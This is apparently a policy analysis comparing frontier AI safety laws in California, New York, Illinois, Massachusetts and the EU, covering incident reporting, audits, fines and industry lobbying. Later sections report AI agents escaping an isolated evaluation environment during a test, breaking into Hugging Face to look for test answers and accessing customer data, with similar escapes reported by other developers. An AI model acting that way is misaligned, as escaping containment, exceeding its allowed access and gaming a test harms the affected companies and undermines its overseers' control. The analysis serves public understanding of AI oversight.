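| Safety framework | Twenty companies had promised one; the major developers published theirs | Adopt one and give the AI Office an unredacted copy | Publish one and follow it | **Penalties for breaking it** |
| Report on each model | System cards, which varied widely in detail | Report to the AI Office before release | Publish a report at release | **A legal duty**, with few rules on detail |
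| Decision to go ahead | Each company applied its own test | Proceed only if risks are acceptable under tiers fixed in advance | Describe how the company decides | Little |
| Outside evaluation | Voluntary | Required, with two exceptions | Say how far outsiders took part | Only the disclosure |
| Security of model weights | Part of the Seoul commitments | Required | Describe the company's own measures | Mainly enforceability |
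| Serious incidents | No general promise to tell governments | Report within two to fifteen days | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | **Reports to the state** |
| Whistleblowers | Not in the Seoul commitments; some companies had internal channels | Suggests basic protections; a separate EU directive applies | Protects safety employees; large developers need an anonymous channel | **Protection even when no other law is broken** |

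The entries in bold go beyond what the companies already did. A company cannot give itself a legal duty to report to California or give its staff a right to sue. Wiener's office described one part of the incident rule as a world first because it covers dangerous deception by a model before anyone is harmed. The summaries of risks from internal use are also new, although the state keeps them confidential.

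The main duties look much less demanding. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they only require developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Wiener's office said that SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems. A developer with a thorough framework in 2025 could have met most of these duties with its existing documents.

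CSIS cites a 2025 University of Oxford study that found company frameworks align a great deal with the Code. CSET judged the Code much more rigorous than the best practice of the time. Both can be right, because a company's framework may cover the same subjects as the Code, such as risk tiers and outside testing, but make less firm commitments.

### Promises and practice

All of this compares the rules with what companies said they did, but some companies were not doing it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index, which CSIS summarises, found that only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. In its tracker of the Seoul commitments, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

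These grades reflect the views of advocacy groups and date from before SB 53 took effect, but they weaken the claim that writing voluntary commitments into law changes nothing. Most large developers would have had to do a lot of work to comply with a law that enforced their Seoul promises. SB 53 instead holds each company to the framework it publishes now, which may promise less.

It is much harder to tell how well companies have complied since January 2026. Outsiders can't always work out which models the law covers, because developers rarely publish how much computing power they use. In May 2026, CSIS could find public estimates above 10^26 operations for only three models, from xAI and OpenAI. San Francisco Public Press had counted five covered companies, including Anthropic, Google and Meta. Anthropic published a compliance framework before the law took effect, so it evidently considers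 itself covered.

A breach may also stay hidden. SB 53 gives the state no power to see what a company redacts, according to San Francisco Public Press. Transformer wrote that, with the audits gone, catching a company that violated its own safety promises would depend almost entirely on "someone inside choosing to speak up". The law protects fewer of those insiders than the July bill would have.

No official figures have been published yet. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature a yearly summary of the incident reports it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will be anonymous, so they will not show which company reported what. A low number could mean that little went wrong, that companies did not report incidents, or that the definitions excluded most of what happened, as they excluded the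 break-in by OpenAI's models in July 2026.

California has not yet settled what full compliance requires. The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 guide, to which Ziosi contributed, still treats how detailed a framework must be as an open choice for the state. It also says California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Until the state decides how much detail is enough, a company with a vague framework can plausibly claim to comply.

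The European record is also short. The AI Office could begin enforcing the Act's rules only in 2026 for new models and must wait until 2027 for models that were already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### What would settle it

The most useful test would compare each company's documents from mid-2025 with its current ones and count the commitments that an outsider could check, such as a named test, a threshold or a required safeguard. If the companies with poor grades now promise and do more, the law has raised the minimum. If the leaders promise less in the documents that the state can enforce, they have adjusted to the law instead. The count would have to include voluntary policies, because a company can keep its more ambitious promises outside its legal framework, as Anthropic does.

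The AI Office could publish how often the Code's signatories avoid external evaluation by claiming that a new model is as safe as an older one. If they do so for most major releases, the strictest part of the safety chapter will have changed very little.

A contested case would best show whether SB 53 requires more than companies already did. If a developer released a model without a safeguard its framework promised and the Attorney General sued, a court would have to decide whether the promise was specific enough to break. The duty to follow a framework adds little to the old voluntary system if companies can escape it by pointing to loose wording in documents they wrote themselves. A win for the state would mean that developers can no longer ignore even promises copied word for word from company policy.

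## What New York's bill lost and kept when it was matched to California's

In June 2025, about three months before California enacted SB 53, New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul then insisted on replacing most of its text with California's. The RAISE Act is the clearest test of whether matching weakens a law, because anyone can compare the bill the legislature passed with the version Hochul signed on 27 March 2026. New York lost its ban on releasing dangerous models and most of the provisions that would have given it early warning of trouble. But the final law added some duties that the original bill lacked, and it includes a few that California's doesn't.

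### How a New York governor can rewrite a bill

A New York governor who dislikes part of a bill can sign it on condition that the legislature later passes a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to change it. Reinvent Albany's *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023) gives a made-up example. The legislature cuts the limit on campaign contributions from $18,000 to $2,000. The governor doesn't want the bad press of a veto, so she signs the bill and the legislature agrees to raise the limit to $12,000 in the next session.

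The governor, the legislative leaders and the bill's sponsors negotiate in private. As far as Reinvent Albany knows, their deal is only a handshake agreement, and the original bill is the law until the amendment passes.

Hochul was using this method years before the RAISE Act. City & State's *How chapter amendments are helping Gov. Kathy Hochul keep legislators happy* (2021) reported a historically high number of approval messages that year from her and her predecessor. *Hochul's Chapter Amendments Could Undermine New Birth Center Law* (Harris, 2022) described a bill to help midwives open birth centres. Although the bill had passed unanimously, legislators asked its supporters to compromise with Hochul or risk a veto. A late rewrite in Albany therefore does not by itself show that an industry arranged it.

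For eight days in March 2026, at least on paper, New York banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, because the original RAISE Act took effect before Hochul signed its amendment. She had signed the June bill on 19 December 2025, and it was due to take effect 90 days later. Counsel Stack's *New York § 1424* (2026), a copy of one section of the original law, gives the date as 19 March 2026. The amendment cleared the legislature on 11 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, but Hochul did not sign it until 27 March.

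### The three versions

The first and last versions are public. The June bill is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and the amendment is the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Hochul's December proposal became known when people who had read it described it to reporters. The fullest accounts are by Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, and by Dayen, the executive editor of The American Prospect.

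| Subject | Bill passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal, December 2025 | Law as amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | No ban | No ban |
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered if the computing cost over $5 million | No special rule | No special rule |
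| Incidents to report | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm | Mostly after harm | Mostly after harm |
| Deadline for most reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Court orders to stop a violation | Attorney General could seek them | Not reported | Not in the Act |
| State office | No new office | Not reported | New office with power to make rules |
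| Start | 90 days after signing | Not reported | 1 January 2027 |

The legislature dropped two other provisions, an annual independent audit and a section on whistleblowers, before California had a law to copy. Both were in the bill State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in March 2025, an earlier print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act*, but neither is in the June text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, a law firm's comparison, nevertheless attributes their removal to the amendment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) lists the audit as part of the law Hochul signed in December.

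### The ban on release

The June bill barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable ..." and required them to put appropriate safeguards in place before deploying one. "Critical harm" meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or crimes by a model acting without meaningful human intervention.

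The ban was broader than most accounts suggest, because the bill defined "deploy" to include a developer's own use of a model, except for training, testing and legal compliance. A company could have broken the law by using a dangerous model in-house to write software. The amended Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to someone else.

Enforcing the ban would have been difficult. The Attorney General would have had to convince a court that a risk was unreasonable before anything had gone wrong, and the bill did not define "unreasonable". Ranjit Singh of the research group Data & Society told Transformer that much would depend on how the Attorney General interpreted "reasonable". Harm done by a person using the model counted only if the developer's conduct was a substantial factor, the misuse was foreseeable, and better design or security could have prevented it.

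Hochul's stated objection fits this part of the bill. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But she could have asked for a definition of unreasonable risk instead of removing the ban. Her objection doesn't explain the changes to the fines or the spending threshold, which were already exact numbers.

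Like SB 53, the amended law only requires a large developer to follow its own framework when deciding whether to release a model that fails a test. The developer can release the model unless it committed in the framework to hold it back.

### Companies and models that dropped out

The June bill would have covered a company that spent heavily on training but sold very little. Transformer gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, AI researcher Ilya Sutskever's start-up. Under the amended law, such a company has a few duties if it trains a large enough model, including incident reports and a basic transparency report. But the Attorney General can seek fines only from large frontier developers, so a company with little revenue could ignore those duties without risking a fine under that clause.

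The June bill counted a model as frontier only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. The cost requirement was a weakness because, as computing gets cheaper, a run of that size will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the bill would have stopped covering it. The amended law uses only the operations threshold.

Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities. The sponsors included it so that the law would apply to companies such as China's DeepSeek, according to Lapowsky. But the June bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so a company whose only such model was a $6 million distillation would have been exempt. One of Lapowsky's sources said of Hochul's proposal, "They just let China off the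 hook," which gives the June bill too much credit.

### Reports before anyone is hurt

The June bill required companies to report events such as the theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting on its own when no user had asked it to, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". New York replaced this list with California's narrower one, under which companies usually report only after harm occurs, even when someone steals a model's weights.

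The original duty to report stolen weights applied only if the theft was evidence of increased risk, so San Francisco Public Press's description of it as unconditional isn't quite right. But the duty still applied much earlier than one triggered by an injury.

The difference would probably have mattered by July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without triggering SB 53's disclosure rules. The June bill would have been in force by then if New York had not changed it. When models escape a test and attack another company, that looks very much like a failure of controls that shows an increased risk of serious harm. OpenAI might have disputed that, but it would have had a legal reason to tell New York within 72 hours.

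Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It runs from when a company has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, even if the company hasn't confirmed it. This is an improvement on California's 15 days, though it applies to far fewer incidents than the sponsors intended.

The state also lost some ability to check companies' claims. The June bill required companies to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It also let the Attorney General see the safety protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them. The amended law makes companies keep unredacted information for five years but gives the state no express right to see it.

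### How much the fines matter

| Maximum fine | Share of $500 million in revenue | Share of $50 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (June bill, first violation) | 2% | 0.02% |
| $30 million (June bill, later violations) | 6% | 0.06% |
| $1 million (amended law, first violation) | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| $3 million (amended law, later violations) | 0.6% | 0.006% |

The 90% cut in fines mattered less than it sounds for the largest developers. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes, and would have taken in the June bill's $10 million in less than two hours. For a company just above the threshold, the original fines would have been a significant expense.

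New York had dropped a heavier penalty earlier. The March 2025 bill set fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing to train its frontier models, and up to 15% for later violations. A developer that had spent $2 billion could have been fined $100 million for its first violation. The legislature replaced that formula with fixed amounts before June.

Losing the power to seek court orders probably matters more than the smaller fines. Under the June bill, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to stop a release. The amended Act provides only for penalties, although it doesn't affect remedies under other laws.

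### What New York gained and kept

San Francisco Public Press estimates that the provisions New York took from SB 53 are about 95% the same as California's text. The newsroom did not publish its method, and the figure covers only the copied provisions. New York also copied California's finding that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily.

Some of the copied text made New York's bill stronger. The June version did not require transparency reports for new models or regular summaries of the risks from using models inside the company. California's definition of catastrophe also requires half as many deaths or serious injuries and includes a model evading its developer's control. The Future of Privacy Forum thought the new framework requirement was more prescriptive about governance and mitigation than the old safety protocol. But the old protocol had to describe "reasonable"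 protections that would appropriately reduce the risk, while a framework only has to describe what the company does.

In the negotiations, legislators won a small change to that wording. As City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* explains, a company must describe "in detail" how it will "handle" risks, not just how it will approach them. The law also differs from SB 53 in these ways:

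- Large developers must file a statement with the state before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. Privately held companies must name everyone who owns 5% or more.
- They must pay the cost of administering the law. A company that fails to file can owe $1,000 a day.
- If a company wants to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, the state has to agree.
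- New York has no counterpart to SB 53's protection for safety whistleblowers.

New York copied California's clause on federal standards almost exactly. New York's clause covers only incident reports, so it is no broader than California's. Companies that use it must send New York copies of what they report to federal authorities.

The most important addition is the new office in the Department of Financial Services, DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust). It can write regulations and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", a power that no California agency has under SB 53. DIGIT might be able to require companies to submit their full frameworks or report thefts of model weights earlier, although a company could argue that the legislature chose the narrower definition of an incident. The office could not plausibly bring back the ban on release. From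 January 2028, it must report every year and recommend any changes the law needs.

The office is just starting its work. In September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, EconoTimes reported that registration had opened and that the Attorney General had set up a team to enforce the law (*New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

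### Who wanted California's text

Gounardes told San Francisco Public Press that Hochul's office insisted on California's approach and that "we could not get them to see our point of view". The office's reasons are harder to establish.

Opponents of the bill spent money on lobbying and advertising in the months before her decision. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York in 2025. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills. Google showed its RAISE Act ads more than six million times. Gounardes said he "felt a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations, and Fox News reported that his co-sponsor, Assembly member Alex Bores, attributed the rewrite to pressure from Big Tech.

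Leading the Future, a super PAC funded partly by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, launched its first attack ad against Bores's campaign for Congress in the week Hochul sent her proposal to the legislature. "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her," one person who had read the proposal told Lapowsky. In May 2026, Politico put the group's spending against Bores at well over $1 million, and by June Newsday was reporting more than $7 million. Money spent in 2026 can't have caused a deal made in December 2025, but the group had already promised to spend $100 million on the midterms, which may have worked as a threat.

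Bores lost the primary in June 2026. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election, but noted that another super PAC had spent $10 million supporting the winner, Micah Lasher. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) cautioned that the result did not prove the spending had worked.

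Both sides also raised money for Hochul. Bores co-hosted an event in October 2025 that brought in nearly $250,000 for her re-election, while the investor Ron Conway and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC, helped her raise money. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that "campaign donations have no impact on government decisions," which does not address lobbying.

The evidence on lobbying is stronger, because people on opposite sides agree about it. OpenAI's Lehane told Politico that the company had been particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the states' governors. Nathan Calvin of Encode said OpenAI had watered down New York's law, largely by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Lehane has reason to exaggerate his influence, Calvin has reason to blame OpenAI, and neither detailed what the company asked for. But Axios'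 *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* had reported in December that AI companies and startups were urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. Hochul's office did not respond to Politico.

Tech:NYC told The New York Times that it wanted the bill to look more like California's, according to Dayen. But Lapowsky's sources said that in the negotiations the group preferred some of the RAISE Act's original wording, and that Hochul's proposal went further than it had asked. Tech:NYC declined to comment. If the sources are right, Hochul was doing more than passing on the local industry's demands. She may have been responding to OpenAI or the venture capitalists, or may have found it convenient to adopt a text that another Democratic governor had already signed.

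OpenAI and other companies probably helped persuade her, but there is no good evidence that the super PAC or campaign donations decided the matter.

### Whether matching was worth the cost

When Hochul signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed the alignment as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" and giving companies clearer expectations. Cooley agreed that a company could now run a single compliance programme for both states, as long as it watched for the differences. The alignment benefits developers, who can use largely the same framework, transparency report and definition of an incident in both states.

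But New York could have spared companies that work without giving up its ban on release. It could have adopted California's documents and definitions and kept the ban, just as it kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. A company that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit. Exempting developers with little revenue also saves them little duplicate work, because California never imposed those duties on them. Ease of compliance is a good argument for copying the incident definition, since two different tests would have made companies assess the same event twice, but it explains the other losses much less well.

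Some critics of a patchwork of state laws remained dissatisfied after New York matched its bill to California's. Wiley still described the amended law as "another unique state standard", and most of Leading the Future's spending against Bores came after the deal.

The better defence of the deal is that it saved the bill from a veto. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless the legislature accepted California's text. Insiders had told Transformer in October that an outright veto was unlikely. Polling found that 84% of New Yorkers supported the bill, so a veto would have been awkward for a governor facing re-election. Still, the sponsors could not be sure she was bluffing. Gounardes called the result a pragmatic compromise.

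The bill's sponsors had relatively little to lose by holding out against Hochul's first proposal. Lapowsky pointed out that the largest developers already had to meet the same requirements in California, so the proposal would mainly have let New York's Attorney General punish them too. One of her sources saw little difference between signing that proposal and vetoing the bill. The final law does more because the sponsors held out for the shorter deadline and the new office.

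Bores told City & State that the deal had proved SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety". New York's law does go further than California's on deadlines, repeat fines and rulemaking, but it now goes no further on whether a company may release a dangerous model. In September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies, Hochul said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI. Nine months earlier, she had insisted on removing the ban that would have let New York ask a court to keep a dangerous model off the market.

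## Whether stricter laws have followed the first ones

New York matched California's law by dropping the strictest parts of its own bill. If matching entrenches a weak design, later state laws should be about as strict as California's. Legislatures in three states provided evidence on this in 2026. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring annual audits. The Massachusetts Senate voted for still stricter rules, but its proposal is stuck in negotiations with the House. California passed two laws on AI auditors and seems to have left SB 53 itself unchanged, although OpenAI had asked for it to be stricter.

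Under California's SB 53, a company writes its own safety rules and the state enforces them. Illinois now has the same arrangement with firmer enforcement. No state has yet enacted a law requiring outsiders to judge how dangerous a model is.

| Subject | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | Massachusetts Senate proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit of compliance | None | Every year from 2028 | Every year from 2027 |
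| Outside evaluation of the risk itself | Optional | Optional | At least every 120 days |
| Theft of model weights | Report if it causes death or injury | Report if it causes death or injury | Report any theft |
| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death or injury | Report if it causes death or injury | Also report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
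| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | Not enacted |

### How the Illinois audit works

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as using "the same core regulatory template" as the California and New York laws. Its main addition is an audit requirement, though it also overrides local AI rules. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), which replaced the bill's whole text in May, shortly before the bill passed, contains the details.

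Every year, a large developer must hire an outside auditor that has employed or contracted experts in frontier model safety. The developer pays, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. Companies pay for their financial audits in much the same way, and the drawback is that an auditor may want to be hired again.

The auditor checks whether the developer has met the Act's rules on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements about risk. It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". It can see whatever it reasonably needs, including the full text of documents the developer published with redactions, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer substantially complied, where and why it materially deviated, and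 how good its internal controls are.

Only the developer is sure to see the whole report. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. Those two offices can also ask for access to the report, but the amendment lets the developer redact what it shows them. The developer must justify each redaction, but officials could still learn that an auditor found a problem without learning exactly what it was.

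Audits begin on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. A company that skips one faces a fine of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for a repeat, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. They describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations in general, but the May amendment limits it to one section of the Act and puts the duty to report incidents in another.

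### Auditing a company against its own promises

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help build a biological weapon, and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. A new model scores 75%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. An Illinois auditor would confirm that the company ran the test, recorded the score and followed its rule. Even if most experts thought a score of 50% was dangerous, the auditor would have no duty to say so.

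Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, made the same point when Pritzker signed it. He told Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, that a company could do everything in its framework and the model could still be "a risky thing to have out in the world". He called the law a huge step forward and said outside evaluation of the models' risks should come next.

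Vague frameworks are another problem. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights cites one company's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input" as a commitment that nobody can meaningfully audit. A company that never consulted an expert would still have kept its word. The audit also gives companies a reason to be vague, since an auditor can only fault them for breaking specific promises.

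The audit addresses a serious weakness of SB 53, under which outsiders may never find out that a company has broken its framework unless an employee tells them. The audit could also go slightly beyond the framework, because it covers Illinois's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who read the full test results and found the company's public account much too reassuring would have to report it. But the auditor would be comparing the company's statements with the company's own evidence, and wouldn't have to test the model.

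SB 315 therefore keeps California's design and adds a way to enforce it.

### Who wanted the Illinois law

The Illinois Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site. Advocates had also sought audits in California and New York but failed both times, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

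Most of the industry's lobby groups opposed the audit. Ninia Linero of TechNet told a committee on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also thought the requirement premature. The field did lack settled auditing standards, but checking a company against rules it wrote itself is less subjective than TechNet implied, and the 2028 start leaves time to train auditors. NYU Stern expects the requirement to create demand for expertise that hardly exists yet.

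OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that the federal government was best placed to lead on frontier safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could help by "advancing aligned frameworks". Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described the endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect the law to be onerous. It also reported that Build American AI, an arm of the super PAC Leading the Future, endorsed the bill only after it passed.

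OpenAI reportedly first backed a different Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have limited the liability of developers that publish safety frameworks. SB 3444 sounds like the competing Illinois bill that Anthropic opposed as a shield against liability. But neither Dougherty nor Transformer mentions SB 3444 in covering SB 315, so OpenAI's support for it is unconfirmed. The slips on which witnesses register for or against an Illinois bill could show whether OpenAI backed it. If it did, it wanted publishing a framework to protect developers from lawsuits, which is close to the deemed compliance it had asked California for in 2025.

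SB 315 is good evidence against the strongest version of the entrenchment argument. Illinois legislators passed it about two months after Hochul signed New York's near-copy of SB 53 in March 2026, and it is stricter than the New York law. The vote came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, so that scandal can't explain it. SB 315 is weaker evidence that states can go beyond what the leading developers will accept, because the two most prominent ones had already accepted it.

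Illinois also made its standard harder to replace with a weaker federal one. California's deemed-compliance clause applies to federal rules on incident reporting. Under the May amendment, Illinois can recognise a federal rule only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. In return, a company that meets such a rule can use it to satisfy the whole Act, not just the incident-reporting part.

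### The Massachusetts proposal

In July the Massachusetts Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill that also covers housing, electric scooters and happy hours. It passed the bill on 23 July, according to *Economic Development Bill* (2026), a Senate press release posted by Senator Will Brownsberger.

The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3178*, the Senate's starting text, mostly follows SB 53 and uses the same thresholds for computing power and annual revenue. It also borrows New York's higher fines for repeat violations and its "in detail" wording for frameworks. New York's legislators had won these small gains from Hochul months earlier, so copying does not always spread the weakest version of a law.

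The same text differs from all three earlier laws in its rules for reporting incidents. A company would have to report any theft or accidental release of a frontier model's weights, even if no one was hurt, and a loss of control that showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Oddly, the drafters kept California's 15-day deadline instead of the 72 hours that New York and Illinois chose.

The larger change came in an amendment from Senator Rush, published as the Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026). It has three parts:

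- Large developers would publish a report on their models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. It would have to include any model used only inside the company that was materially more capable than the ones it had released.
- An outside auditor would check compliance every year, much as in Illinois.
- Outside evaluators would assess each kind of catastrophic risk themselves, at least every 120 days.

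A developer must be evaluated at least every 120 days and must also engage an evaluator within 30 days of publishing each risk report. News reports generally leave out the second requirement and describe the evaluations as happening every four months. A developer that published risk reports every 180 days would need extra evaluations between reports to meet the 120-day rule, for a total of about four a year. If it published reports every 120 days instead, it would need only three.

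Evaluators would get access to the company's most capable models and to unredacted documents, and could question the company. They would say whether they disagreed with its risk report, whether its redactions were appropriate, and how far its models could automate AI research. They would publish their findings themselves within 30 days of delivering them, with redactions only on the grounds the bill allows. In the biological weapons example, an evaluator could test the model that scored 75% and tell the public that the company had set its threshold too high.

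The state could not use the findings to stop a company from developing AI, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). In that respect, the proposal is milder than New York's abandoned ban on dangerous releases. But it would depart from SB 53's design by requiring someone other than the developer to assess the danger, and that assessor could publicly contradict the company.

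### How the companies split over Massachusetts

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI and Google opposed it, as The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* first reported. Google's reasons have had little coverage, but OpenAI stated its reasons publicly, and they are the clearest example so far of a developer asking for harmonization to oppose a stricter bill.

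In August letters to Massachusetts lawmakers, OpenAI executives suggested an annual audit like the one in Illinois and warned of "fragmented oversight", according to PYMNTS. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy team, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers, and said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together.

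The comparison explains the difference well, but it doesn't obviously favour OpenAI. A car with working brake lights can still have an engine that might explode, and the Massachusetts Senate was worried about roughly that kind of danger.

The fragmentation argument is also weaker here than for incident reports. An evaluation that no other state requires is new work, but it doesn't conflict with anything California or Illinois requires, and every state could use the same published evaluation. OpenAI's complaint is about the burden and should be judged on that basis.

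OpenAI said the evaluations would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could help protect against the risks lawmakers fear. The amendment does not require a company to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model, so any delay would come from the demands on staff or from the company's reluctance to release a model that an evaluator was about to criticise. Such delays could still occur, especially with three or four evaluations a year.

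The companies have a better objection to the timetable. Evaluations could begin in January 2027, but the Attorney General would have up to a year after the law took effect to publish standards for evaluators. Developers might have to give outsiders access to their most dangerous models before the state had decided who was qualified. Legislators could fix this by postponing the evaluations, as Illinois did with its audits.

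In September, Lehane wrote that OpenAI supported "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation, but he did not say it supported the evaluations. He explained that OpenAI would rather the federal government require technical assessments, because it can set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications and access to sensitive information. That preference is reasonable, but Congress has passed no such requirement, so relying on federal law would for now leave developers to decide whether anyone outside checks their models.

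OpenAI thus treated the Illinois law as the minimum for states that had done less, and as close to the most that Massachusetts should require. But its position has shifted before. The Next Web reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it, and then backed stronger versions in New York and Illinois. If Massachusetts enacts the evaluations, OpenAI may well cite them as part of the national standard.

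### A bill waiting on a deadline

The Massachusetts House had passed its own version of the economic development bill on 8 July, 148 to 2, without frontier AI rules. Since 30 July, a committee of three senators and three representatives has been trying to reconcile it with the Senate version. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that the talks were still stuck on 3 December. Unfinished bills expire when the session ends on 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would also have to approve the final bill.

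The bill is one of 12 in such negotiations, and the two chambers could disagree about many parts of it besides AI, so it would be wrong to blame OpenAI and Google for the delay without further evidence.

The final text will be more informative. If the committee keeps the annual audit and drops the evaluations, Massachusetts will have gone exactly as far as OpenAI asked, which would be the best evidence yet that an earlier law can limit how strict later ones become. If the evaluations survive, a state will have gone beyond the SB 53 design against the wishes of two leading developers. If the whole bill dies over housing or another issue, the outcome will show very little about AI policy, and supporters will have to start again in the new session.

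### The Hugging Face break-in and SB 53

California's law was already in force in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face said the agents were looking for the answers to a test and accessed five customer datasets.

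The incident reportedly did not trigger SB 53's reporting duties because it did not meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Nobody stole a frontier model's weights. The loss of control did not count because it caused no deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so it did not count as a catastrophe.

The break-in may not fit the law's remaining category, dangerous deception by a model. The agents bypassed OpenAI's controls, but that doesn't necessarily mean they deceived anyone, and the state would also have to show a material increase in catastrophic risk. OpenAI disclosed the break-in itself. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, and The Next Web says none of them triggered the law.

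Illinois's law looks stricter than California's on most points, but it copied California's incident categories almost word for word, including their most important gap. Its audits and shorter, 72-hour deadline would therefore have made no difference, because a company doesn't have to report an event that doesn't count as an incident. The Massachusetts definition would probably have covered the break-in, as long as the loss of control demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

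### OpenAI's request to change the law

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a legal duty to disclose hacks by AI agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to change SB 53. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

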